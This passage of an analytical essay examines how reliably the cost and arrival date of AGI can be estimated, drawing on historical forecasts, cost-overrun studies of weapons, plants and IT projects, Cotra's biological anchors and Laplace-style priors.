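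Without Mahoney's figure, the dollar estimates for building a single machine run from $25 million for the toddler to $100 billion at the top of Yudkowsky's range, a factor of 4,000. Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years falls between them, at $390 million if each person costs what Goertzel assumed. Part of the remaining gap still comes from different targets. In his undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, Goertzel asks for a few million dollars to build a prototype toddler in three to five years, and hundreds of millions, about a hundred times as much, to bring the same design to adult level in the same time.

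The rest of the gap has more to do with which ideas each person thought were already available. Goertzel had a 900-page book describing his design, so he could estimate how many programmers he needed to build it. Good had no design for the lizard and allowed for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. McCarthy thought the ideas were missing, and by 1977 he was already giving his range of five to 500 years. Low, narrow estimates tend to come from people who believe they have the ideas, and those estimates are only as good as that belief, which the number of programmers doesn't help to check.

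### Failed estimates and untested ones

Good's date failed because 1978 passed without the machine he had predicted. Cyc's plan was also tested, since the project got its planned decade and more than two decades after that. Goertzel's 2010 budget is harder to judge because it was a request for funding, and he could count on only enough money for a handful of people over the next two years. If nobody hired the 33 people in the budget, the absence of an AGI toddler five years later doesn't show whether they could have built one.

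That protects the estimate from refutation but doesn't make it credible. Funders often turn down a plan because they doubt it, and Goertzel complained that a wealthy donor who consulted the local university's AI expert would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. There had also been a partial trial from 1998 to 2001, when a 45-person AGI research team at his company Webmind worked on an earlier form of the same design. If the team was at full strength for three years, it put in 135 person-years, close to the 165 in his 2010 plan. Goertzel said the work taught his group a good deal, including what not to do. It didn't produce toddler-level AI, which is some evidence against the later figure, though the later team would have started with a better design.

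In his FAQ, he also wrote that he expected human-level AGI between 2020 and 2035 without massive funding. Whether he was right will be clear within ten years, whatever happens to his own project.

### The record of dated predictions

Many more people have predicted a date than a cost. Armstrong and Sotala analysed a collection of date forecasts and found that they tended to cluster 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. If people in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all expect AI in twenty years, they are predicting 1980, 2000 and 2020, and at most one of those dates can be close. This pattern suggests that something other than evidence influences the forecasts, possibly that twenty years is soon enough to interest an audience but long enough that the forecaster may have retired before the prediction can be checked.

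The collection is a weak basis for general conclusions. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by futurists who had mostly met on the same mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser lists 29 others, but a total of 65 leaves only 19.) The contractors who gathered the forecasts worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Yudkowsky was active on those mailing lists. A search that began among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts. The collection also has only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and all three extrapolated computing power.

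Muehlhauser places the peak of early optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973, and thinks people commonly exaggerate how widespread it was. One famous example of this optimism is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky was certainly optimistic, and wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

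Other experts at the time disagreed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organisers, said in 1961 that suitable hardware would probably exist within a decade, but that designing a computer to work with patterns and vague similarities might require "very penetrating insights". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022. Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics published less, since most early AI papers say nothing about timing and people who expect slow progress have less reason to announce it.

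He thinks that a few hours with Minsky's circle might have won him over in the 1960s, but that more than forty hours of careful reading would probably have brought him closer to Shannon's view. He admits he can't be sure of this now that he knows how things turned out.

Muehlhauser found only one clear wave of excessive optimism about human-level AI. This weakens the common argument that people should discount today's forecasts because AI researchers have repeatedly been wildly optimistic. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial tasks, and senior researchers were already warning against exaggeration in 1984.

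Any tally of failed forecasts is also biased if it is made before AGI exists, because only forecasts that named too early a date can have failed by then. In 1992, a reader of the 1972 survey could have marked 27% of the answers as too optimistic but none as too pessimistic.

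## How wrong are estimates for other projects that depend on discoveries?

AGI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can compare an estimate of its cost with the actual cost. Researchers have made that comparison for weapons, chemical plants and software. In weapons and chemical plants, the typical error grows with the amount of new technology. The problem in software is instead that a few projects miss their estimates by enormous amounts.

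### Weapons

*Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) compares early and late cost estimates for 22 American fighters, bombers, transport aircraft and missiles. For each, it divides the latest estimate of the average production cost by the earliest, so a factor of 3 means that the estimate tripled.

The average factor was 6.5. Part of this came from inflation and from smaller orders, which raise the cost of each unit. Two analysts separately adjusted for both and got averages of 3.2 and 2.4. Technical experts also sorted the weapons by the size of the advance that each one required:

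| Technical advance | Number of weapons | Average factor (first analyst) | Average factor (second analyst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The factors for large advances ranged from 0.8 to 14.7. In three of those ten cases, the earliest available estimate dated from late in the programme, when the engineers knew much more. Without these three, the averages rise to 6.7 and 4.4. On the other hand, the experts may have been quicker to call a programme ambitious if they knew it had run into trouble.

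Schedules overran by less than costs. Ten of the weapons took 1.5 times as long as predicted on average, which made them an average of two years late entering service. The worst took 2.5 times as long as predicted.

Marshall and Meckling thought that most of the cost error came from changes to the design, and that errors in pricing a fixed design were small by comparison. An estimator would price the weapon as first drawn, and then a guidance system meant to weigh a few hundred pounds would turn out to weigh a ton, or a programme would need 45 test models instead of 15. Goertzel's payroll estimate for an AGI toddler has the same weakness, because it also prices the initial design.

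Some of the optimism was probably deliberate. The Air Force usually paid contractors whatever a project cost plus a fee, so a contractor could win the work by quoting a low price and lose little when the cost rose. A company spending its own money has less reason to underestimate the cost on purpose.

### Chemical plants

Private companies' estimates were also much too low. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) identified technological innovation as a main source of error in every type of system it examined. A follow-up study, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), collected 106 estimates for 40 plants in the United States and Canada and removed the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the owner wanted the plant to produce.

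The earliest estimates, made while the process was still in research and development, averaged 49% of the actual cost. There were only seven of these, but the 18 estimates in the next group averaged just 62%. The 24 latest and most detailed estimates averaged 93%. Nearly all the error was underestimation, whereas the industry usually assumed that an early estimate might be 40% too high or too low and that the errors would cancel out on average.

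Merrow and colleagues fitted an equation that explains 83% of the variation in these errors. With the plant's complexity and two lesser factors held at their averages, it becomes

$$\frac{\text{estimated cost}}{\text{actual cost}} \approx 1.05 - 0.003N - kD$$

*N* is the percentage of the investment that goes into steps nobody has used commercially. *D* measures how vague the project is, from 2 for a plant with a known site and finished engineering to 8 for one with neither. The penalty for vagueness, *k*, is 0.040 for a process that is ready or nearly ready for commercial use, and 0.064 for one still in research and development.

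For a fully defined plant with no new technology, the equation puts the estimate at 97% of the actual cost. For an entirely new process still in research and development, with no site or engineering, it gives about 24%, so the plant would cost about four times the estimate. New technology accounts for 30 of the 73 percentage points between the two, and vague project definition accounts for the rest, although vagueness lowers the percentage more when the process is unproven. The 24% figure is an extrapolation, because new technology made up only 29% of the investment in the average estimate. Still, a factor of four is in line with the factors of 3.4 to 5.0 for weapons that required large advances.

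Many of the plants also produced less than their designers promised. Of the 43 with production records, 22 failed to reach 85% of their intended output in the second half of their first year. A plant running at half its capacity costs nearly twice as much to build per unit of output, which a comparison of construction budgets leaves out.

These findings are of limited use for AGI because both studies mostly cover projects that began with a working idea. Marshall and Meckling deliberately left out basic research and studied only applications of new ideas. By their definition, the first jet engine was a new idea and a jet aircraft was an application of it. So estimates are off by roughly a factor of three to five when someone has already made the conceptual advance. Marshall and Meckling didn't think basic research was any easier to predict, and noted that experts had often failed to see the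 potential of new ideas.

### Software

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 information technology (IT) projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. The most extreme case was a small customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

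Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) gave the underlying counts in an *Author's clarification*. Of the 4,677 projects, 1,870 went over budget and 495 cost more than twice the estimate, or about one in nine. Among those 495, the chance that a project's cost exceeds *x* times its estimate is roughly

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}$$

This is a heavy tail. The formula implies that 5% of the projects that at least double in cost will cost more than 20 times the estimate. The mean is finite but the variance isn't, so a manager can't rely on past projects to show how large the next overrun could be. Even more projects cost over ten times the estimate than the formula implies.

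A newer study by Flyvbjerg and others covers 11,011 projects of 23 types, including 5,360 in IT, according to a summary by the blogger Percival. Only 41% of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. But among the IT projects that ran more than 50% over, the average overrun was 453%. The exponent that corresponds to 1.3 in the formula was 0.92, and any value below 1 makes the mean infinite. The two studies therefore imply different answers to whether the mean overrun for IT projects is finite, which is a good reason to be wary of any quoted mean.

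Most of these projects didn't depend on a discovery. Many were ordinary business systems for managing supplies, staff or accounts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme overruns come from connections between components, because a fault in one component forces changes in others. They simulated projects with 300 components, let one component overrun, and spread the extra cost to everything that depended on it. The simulated overruns were roughly consistent with the same kind of heavy tail. This was an easy test, since they gave two components 75 and 25 connections from the start, but it shows how a project made of familiar parts could become extremely expensive. The sceptic who doubted that thousands of narrow AI programs would add up to a human had much the same worry.

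### The genome, the atomic bomb and fusion

Statistics like these say little about very large scientific projects, because there have been so few. Three well-known ones ended quite differently.

In 1988, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended spending $200 million a year for about 15 years, $3 billion in total, to map and sequence the human genome. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and announced its completion in April 2003, two years early, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Biologists had been able to read DNA since the 1970s, but they had no cheap way to read three billion letters of it. Sequencing cost several dollars a letter at the time, so sequencing alone would have cost far more than the budget. The plan therefore relied on a large fall in price, but not on a new principle. A generous definition of completion also helped, since about 8% of the genome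 was still missing in 2003. Other researchers filled in nearly all of it only in 2022, with newer methods.

The atomic bomb depended on much more that was new. In 1941, Britain's MAUD Committee estimated that a plant to separate enough uranium for three bombs a month would cost £5 million, about $20 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The American plant that used the committee's proposed method cost about $500 million, 25 times as much. In December 1942, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the whole programme would cost $400 million to $500 million, with a good chance of a bomb in the first half of 1945. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, four to five times Bush's estimate, and tested its first bomb on July 16, 1945, about two weeks after that period ended.

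When Bush reported, physicists understood fission and had just run the first reactor, but nobody had separated uranium on an industrial scale, and plutonium existed only in minute amounts. In 1944, measurements showed that the planned design wouldn't work with plutonium from a reactor, so the Los Alamos laboratory had to switch to a much harder one. The project nearly met its date partly because the government kept paying, including for several production methods at once, and with a fixed budget the bomb would probably have taken much longer.

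Fusion researchers have lacked a fixed method and have had limited money. In 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan that estimated when a demonstration reactor would be built under several levels of funding. The date was about 1990 at the highest level and 1993, 1998 or 2005 at the middle levels. At the lowest level, fusion might never arrive. Congress didn't sustain the funding for even the slower schedules, and no demonstration reactor exists.

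Nobody has tested what would have happened with the money, so the plan can't prove that only money was missing, though supporters of fusion sometimes cite it as proof. The Sun shows that fusion is possible, much as the brain does for intelligence, but in 1976 researchers didn't know how to hold a hot enough plasma for long enough, or which materials would survive years inside a reactor. The international reactor ITER, which governments agreed to build in 2006, is some evidence that the plan's dates were too early even with funding. ITER was supposed to start operating in 2016, and its managers now expect research to begin in 2034.

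| Project | Estimate | Outcome | Unknown at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | $3 billion over about 15 years | $2.7 billion, two years early | How to sequence cheaply enough |
| Atomic bomb (1942 estimate) | $400 million to $500 million, first half of 1945 | About $2 billion, July 1945 | How to produce the material in bulk, and a bomb design that worked with plutonium |
| Fusion (1976 plan) | A demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on funding | No reactor, and much less funding | How to confine the plasma, and what to build the reactor from |

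The genome and bomb projects fit the pattern of larger cost errors for larger advances, but three famous projects aren't enough to establish it. Fusion has no final cost, so we can't calculate a cost factor for it.

### Projects that drop out

A list of completed projects includes the Human Genome Project and the atomic bomb but leaves out fusion power. Such a list has survivorship bias because it underrepresents failures. Suppose ten projects each have a budget of $1 billion. Six finish at a cost of $2 billion each. The other four would need $20 billion each, so their sponsors give up. The finished projects cost twice their budgets, but the average for all ten would have been 9.2 times.

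The studies all have some version of this problem. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated projects because organisations rarely keep final figures for them, and only 29 of the 367 firms they approached shared any data. Merrow and colleagues studied plants that companies had actually built. In their earlier research on ten energy projects, the estimates for all ten rose sharply, and companies built only four. Marshall and Meckling kept some cancelled weapons in their sample, but they could only use the last estimate before cancellation, which may be well below the cost of finishing the weapon.

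Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including terminated projects would make the record look worse. They are probably right, but sponsors also cancel projects for reasons unrelated to cost. In the 1950s the United States was developing intercontinental missiles with air-breathing engines. Rapid progress in ballistic missiles made them much less useful, which would have been a reason to cancel them even if they were on budget.

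### Which projects are comparable?

A common way to correct an estimate is to find a set of similar past projects, called a reference class, and multiply the estimate by their typical error. Suppose someone estimates that developing AGI will cost another $1 trillion:

| Reference class | Actual cost divided by estimate | Corrected cost of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | 0.9 | $0.9 trillion |
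| IT projects, median | 1.0 | $1 trillion |
| Weapons with a small technical advance | 1.3 to 1.4 | $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion |
| IT projects, mean | 1.8 | $1.8 trillion |
| Chemical plants, earliest estimates | About 2 | $2 trillion |
| Weapons with a large technical advance | 3.4 to 5.0 | $3.4 trillion to $5 trillion |
| Manhattan Project, 1942 estimate | 4 to 5 | $4 trillion to $5 trillion |
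| British uranium plant, 1941 estimate | 25 | $25 trillion |

The choice of class changes the answer by a factor of nearly 30, and several choices are defensible. AGI will be software, so the IT projects are a natural comparison, but hardly any of them attempted something that nobody had done before. The genome project is a reasonable choice for someone who thinks that today's methods only need more computing power. Someone who thinks a conceptual advance is missing will find it irrelevant and may prefer the British uranium plant, but that is a single case, and it stands out because it went so badly. Knight's complaint about loose groups of similar cases applies here, because the person choosing the class has to judge which similarities matter, and that judgement is most of what people disagree about.

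The large-advance weapons are probably the best of these reference classes for a new system built on ideas that already work, because there are ten of them instead of one and they were far beyond anything engineers had built before. However, the factors describe production costs. Marshall and Meckling say that development costs behaved in much the same way, but they don't give the figures.

None of the classes consists of projects that people budgeted for before anyone had the central idea. Such a class would be very hard to assemble, because people seldom budget for a project they don't know how to begin, and when they do, they often abandon the project.

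One response is to use several classes together, as the researcher Tom Davidson did when he estimated the date of AGI. Giving equal weight to factors of 0.9, 4 and 25 produces a median cost of $4 trillion and a mean of about $10 trillion, with most of the mean coming from the uranium plant's factor of 25. The forecaster still has to choose the weights, but other people can see them and argue for different ones.

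Anyone who applies a correction also needs to know whether the estimate already includes one. Merrow and colleagues warned that some companies had begun to build the study's results into their estimates, so an evaluator who applied the equation again would count the same overrun twice. An AGI forecaster who has read about cost overruns may also have already raised their estimate. If they reached the $1 trillion by multiplying $250 billion by four to be safe, multiplying by four again gives $4 trillion, when the weapons record supports only $1 trillion.

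## Can computing power bound the cost without a known design?

Past projects can help correct an estimate only once someone has made one. Forecasters with no design to price have often started by estimating how much computation the human brain performs, then working out when a machine could match that at an affordable price.

### Moravec's forecast

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need computing power of 10 trillion operations a second. He calculated that if hardware kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The price falls ten-thousandfold between those dates, halving about every 18 months.

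Readers still disagree about whether Moravec was forecasting AI or only hardware. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on her forecast, says Moravec seemed to expect transformative effects from AI between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Another commenter cites a passage that puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. A third says Moravec treated affordable hardware as a prerequisite for serious research.

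One commenter estimates that computers crossed Moravec's threshold in 2008. Human-level AI didn't follow, so either Moravec's figure was too low or people didn't have the right program. We can't tell which from his calculation, because it covers only the speed of the finished machine, not the work of producing a mind to run on it.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) also estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), which she associates with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. She assumed that researchers would have two to five years to work on the model, but only the architectures and algorithms of 2020.

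She assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a comparable model would need ten times as many, because machine designs are probably less efficient. From the proportions of existing neural networks, she estimated that this model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The computation needed for training is then

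$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computation the model performs per second of experience, and *P* is its number of parameters. *K* and α come from data on earlier models and determine how many training examples the model needs. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

*H* is the horizon, roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. It might be a few minutes at most for a customer service call, but could be years for running a company. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. Astral Codex Ten reduces the formula to about 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon. A horizon of nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, therefore requires about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

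This method starts from the brain's running speed, but Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* points out that there is no single obvious answer to how much computation "trained" the human brain. Cotra therefore used six anchors. Three are neural networks with different horizons, and the others come from a human lifetime, the genome and evolution:

| Anchor | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Cost at 2020 prices | Largest reduction from better algorithms by 2100 |
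|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | $10¹¹ | 100-fold |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% | $10¹⁴ | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | $3 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | $3 × 10¹⁷ | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon (hours to decades) | 10³⁸ | 15% | $10²¹ | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | $10²⁴ | 100,000-fold |

The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. Their weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% is the chance that even the computation in the evolution anchor wouldn't be enough.

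The lifetime anchor starts far below the figure in the table. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She then reduced the probability of the smallest training runs, because if they were enough to produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. That raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

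To estimate evolution's total computation, she multiplied 10²¹ creatures alive at a time by 10⁴ FLOP per second each, about what a tiny worm's nervous system performs, and by 10¹⁶ seconds. The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but must train over horizons of years.

### From FLOP to dollars and dates

Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, which is 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that price, the computing in the medium-horizon anchor would cost $300,000 trillion, or 3,000 years of world output.

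The forecast depends on how quickly the cost of the training run falls. In Cotra's model, the price of computation halves every two and a half years. For the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms also halve the required computation every two years until they have reduced it a thousandfold. By 2045, a dollar buys about 10²⁰ FLOP and the run needs 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, so it costs about $300 billion.

The forecast also depends on how much someone is willing to pay. The model sets the budget for the largest training run at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles it every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. If the United States produced $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, that limit is about $440 billion in 2045. Under these assumptions, the medium-horizon run first becomes affordable around 2044. Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that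 the full calculation, which spreads probability widely around all six anchors, gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

The same run costs a million times less in 2045 than in 2020, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of a thousand. Any cost estimate from this method therefore applies only to a particular year.

### Where the missing ideas enter

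Cotra allowed for missing ideas by giving a 10% chance that no anchor would work with 2020 methods. She assumed that in this case there would be no transformative AI this century, which she called somewhat conservative. This leaves a 90% chance that researchers could succeed with existing methods, given enough computation and suitable training data. She wrote that someone might reasonably put the chance that these methods would fail at 25%, but she didn't see how anyone could defend 50%.

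Cotra's forecast accounts for later ideas mainly by lowering the computation requirement over time. She distinguished gradual improvements from a "breakthrough" that would turn an impossible training run into a feasible one. She assumed a smooth rate for gradual improvements, which is reasonable if researchers find many small ones. A conceptual advance might reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude at once, or provide an ability that the old method could not achieve with any amount of computation.

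Yudkowsky doubts that the amount of computation the brain uses shows how much AGI needs, because the method for building AGI is still unknown. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the kind of change he expected to the invention of the aeroplane. Nobody could build one in 1900, but people could in 1920. A chart of steady improvements in engines wouldn't have shown when flight would become possible.

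The comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue contain a more testable version of this dispute. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that computation deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to AI has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, replied that a constant number of researchers can keep finding new algorithms. She asked whether any amount of computation would let chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program, compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

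Christiano described a comparison of chess programs in which the relative importance of hardware and software seems to depend on the target level of play. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation. Modern hardware would have reduced that spending by much more than a factor of a thousand, so hardware seems to matter more for reaching the 1995 level. But software matters more for reaching the 2015 level, because the old software can't make good use of that much extra computation.

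Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra computation helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range. If he is right, computation can substitute for ideas only within the range of a known method. Cotra's larger anchors assume that the methods of 2020 would keep improving with 8 to 18 orders of magnitude more computation than anyone had tried, and chess gives some reason to doubt that.

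### Bounding instead of pinpointing

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts many of these criticisms in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training that the model describes. He agrees that computation probably isn't the only obstacle, since giving a model enough attempts at a task such as scientific research may be prohibitively hard. He also thinks a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could bring transformative AI much sooner.

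He still finds the model useful for judging which probabilities are defensible. It projects that by 2060 there will be enough affordable computation to train models ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks. Researchers will also have had about 40 years to remove other obstacles. He puts the chance of transformative AI by then at 50%, and would have trouble understanding anyone who went below 25% or above 75%. He puts the chance by 2100 at two in three, and considers anything from one in three to 90% defensible. He puts the chance by 2036 at 10% or more, and doesn't think more than 50% is defensible.

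This answers the complaint that the model doesn't describe how AI will develop, because a bound doesn't need to. It answers Yudkowsky less well. Karnofsky expects abundant computation to create strong incentives to solve whatever else is missing. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about how quickly people find ideas, and the brain's computation provides no evidence for it.

### If researchers must first discover the brain's algorithm

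Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because the methods of 2020 needed much more data than a human child. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes assumes, without fully believing it, that human intelligence relies on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, that people could understand it, and that someone will eventually discover it.

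On those assumptions, the fact that no company has trained such a system cheaply isn't evidence that it would be expensive, because the algorithm is still unknown. Byrnes also rejects the thousandfold increase. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is already for a computer imitating neurons, so he thinks that adding a penalty for machine inefficiency counts that inefficiency twice. A direct implementation should need even less. His example is a group of 30 neurons that produce a repeating wave, which a programmer could replace with one line of code that calculates a sine.

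He concludes that it is plausible that training would cost less than $10 million, and also plausible that it would take less than ten years to get from understanding the algorithm to using it at industrial scale. By "plausible" he means a probability of more than about 25%. His estimate for the engineering starts from the seven years between AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the current boom in neural networks, and the language model GPT-2 in 2019. He shortens this to three to six years because much of the equipment and expertise would carry over. Training might add less than five years.

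Byrnes gives no date or price for the conceptual advance, so his $10 million covers only a training run after researchers have made it. If the advance takes thousands of people 50 years, it will cost far more than anything the anchor measures.

### Which number was wrong

By 2026, forecasters could compare several of Cotra's assumptions with what had happened. Astral Codex Ten's comparison relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up its own development. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, though they left out the growing length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, where they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the figure Crox took from Epoch AI was 3 times.

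Over five years, 1.3-fold annual algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a fixed result by a factor of about 4, and threefold annual progress by a factor of 243. At the faster rate, algorithms would take a little over six years to achieve the thousandfold reduction that the medium-horizon anchor allows by 2100.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-classification programs, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She chose longer halving times, of two to three and a half years, because training a transformative model might require progress on several problems at once. Even the 16-month figure implies only 1.7-fold annual progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones,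 and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

The estimated date for reaching the medium-horizon anchor depends heavily on how fast computation grows. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude short of the anchor. Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation, which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. If growth were constant, the gap would close in about 2041 at the expected rate and about 2031 at the actual rate. The post also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in hardware use alone, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

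So Cotra's main error concerned ideas more than hardware, but those ideas were improvements to a known approach. According to Astral Codex Ten, there has been no paradigm change since 2020 of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. That is evidence for treating ordinary algorithmic progress as a rate, but it doesn't show that the same rate will lead to AGI, because Epoch AI's figure describes how efficiently researchers can train existing kinds of model. Astral Codex Ten's observation that 2030 is in line with current opinion adds little support, since current opinion may be wrong too.

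Some critics think this retrospective is too favorable. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating the computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can confirm that yet, because nobody has built the system, but her figure may be less specific to 2020 than it appears. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports David Schneider-Joseph's point that her reference points for comparing brains with machines included kidneys and dialysis machines, and leaves and solar panels, which would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet if better algorithms halve the computation required every two years, it changes by a factor of about a thousand over 20 years. The criticism applies less to her estimate of training data, which came from recent neural networks.

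### An upper bound with a condition

Kosoy explained that the biological figure is an upper bound if people can find an algorithm at least as efficient as evolution's, and can do so reasonably soon after the hardware becomes available. If evolution found the best possible algorithm, researchers who also find it can match evolution's result with the same amount of computation, and if evolution found a worse one, they may need less.

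This condition is more demanding for some anchors than for others. The lifetime anchor gives a very low ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only for someone who has discovered how the brain learns. The evolution anchor requires much less insight, since researchers could in principle repeat natural selection, but its ceiling is 10¹⁷ times higher. That figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the creatures to live in. In the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, one commenter suggests a graphics card for each of 10 billion human-sized creatures. At 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, the cards would increase the total computation by about half, although the commenter also expects that better simulation methods could make the total far smaller.

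None of the anchors gives a lower bound, because an unknown algorithm could be more efficient than the brain. The upper bound also covers only a training run. If final runs used the same shares of research computing as at the three companies examined earlier, the $300 billion run in 2045 would imply a total computing budget of about $1.3 trillion to $3.1 trillion, excluding salaries and the cost of any conceptual advance the run depended on.

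## How can a forecast be built when even the number of missing advances is unknown?

Nobody knows how many conceptual advances AGI still needs. A forecaster can ignore that number and base the forecast only on how long people have been trying to build AGI, or can treat the number as one more uncertain quantity.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for something that has never happened. Treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown probability *p* of producing AGI, and suppose that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that *N* trials all fail is then the average of (1 − *p*)ᴺ over those values:

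$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N \, dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

After *N* failures, the chance that the next *m* trials also fail is

$$\frac{1/(N+m+1)}{1/(N+1)} = \frac{N+1}{N+m+1}$$

With *m* = 1, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This is equivalent to imagining one success and one failure before the first real trial.

People usually date the field of AI from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. By 2026 that makes 70 years without AGI, so the rule gives a 71/81, or 88%, chance of another ten years without it. That leaves about a 12% chance of AGI within ten years.

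Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did the same calculation from 2020 and got 20% by 2036, but he rejected the rule because in 1956 it would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a rule whose initial probabilities are far too high still gives probabilities that are too high after 70 years.

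His other complaint, that the length of a trial is arbitrary, is a less serious problem than the excessive optimism at the start. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first ten years falls from 91% to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. The choice matters much less now. For the ten years from 2026, switching from one-year to one-month trials raises the forecast only from 12.3% to 12.5%.

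### A lower starting point

Davidson kept the trials but chose a lower probability that the first one would succeed. If this first-trial probability is 1/*F*, then after *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{F + n/v}$$

Davidson called *v* the number of virtual successes. It measures how firmly the forecaster holds the initial guess, and Laplace's rule is the case in which *F* is 2 and *v* is 1. Suppose a forecaster starts with a chance of 1 in 100 and then sees 100 years of failure. If *v* is 1, the estimate halves to 1 in 200. If *v* is 10, it falls only to 1 in 110, and if *v* is 0.1, it falls to 1 in 1,100. Davidson found the last two updates unreasonable and preferred values of *v* from 0.5 to 1.

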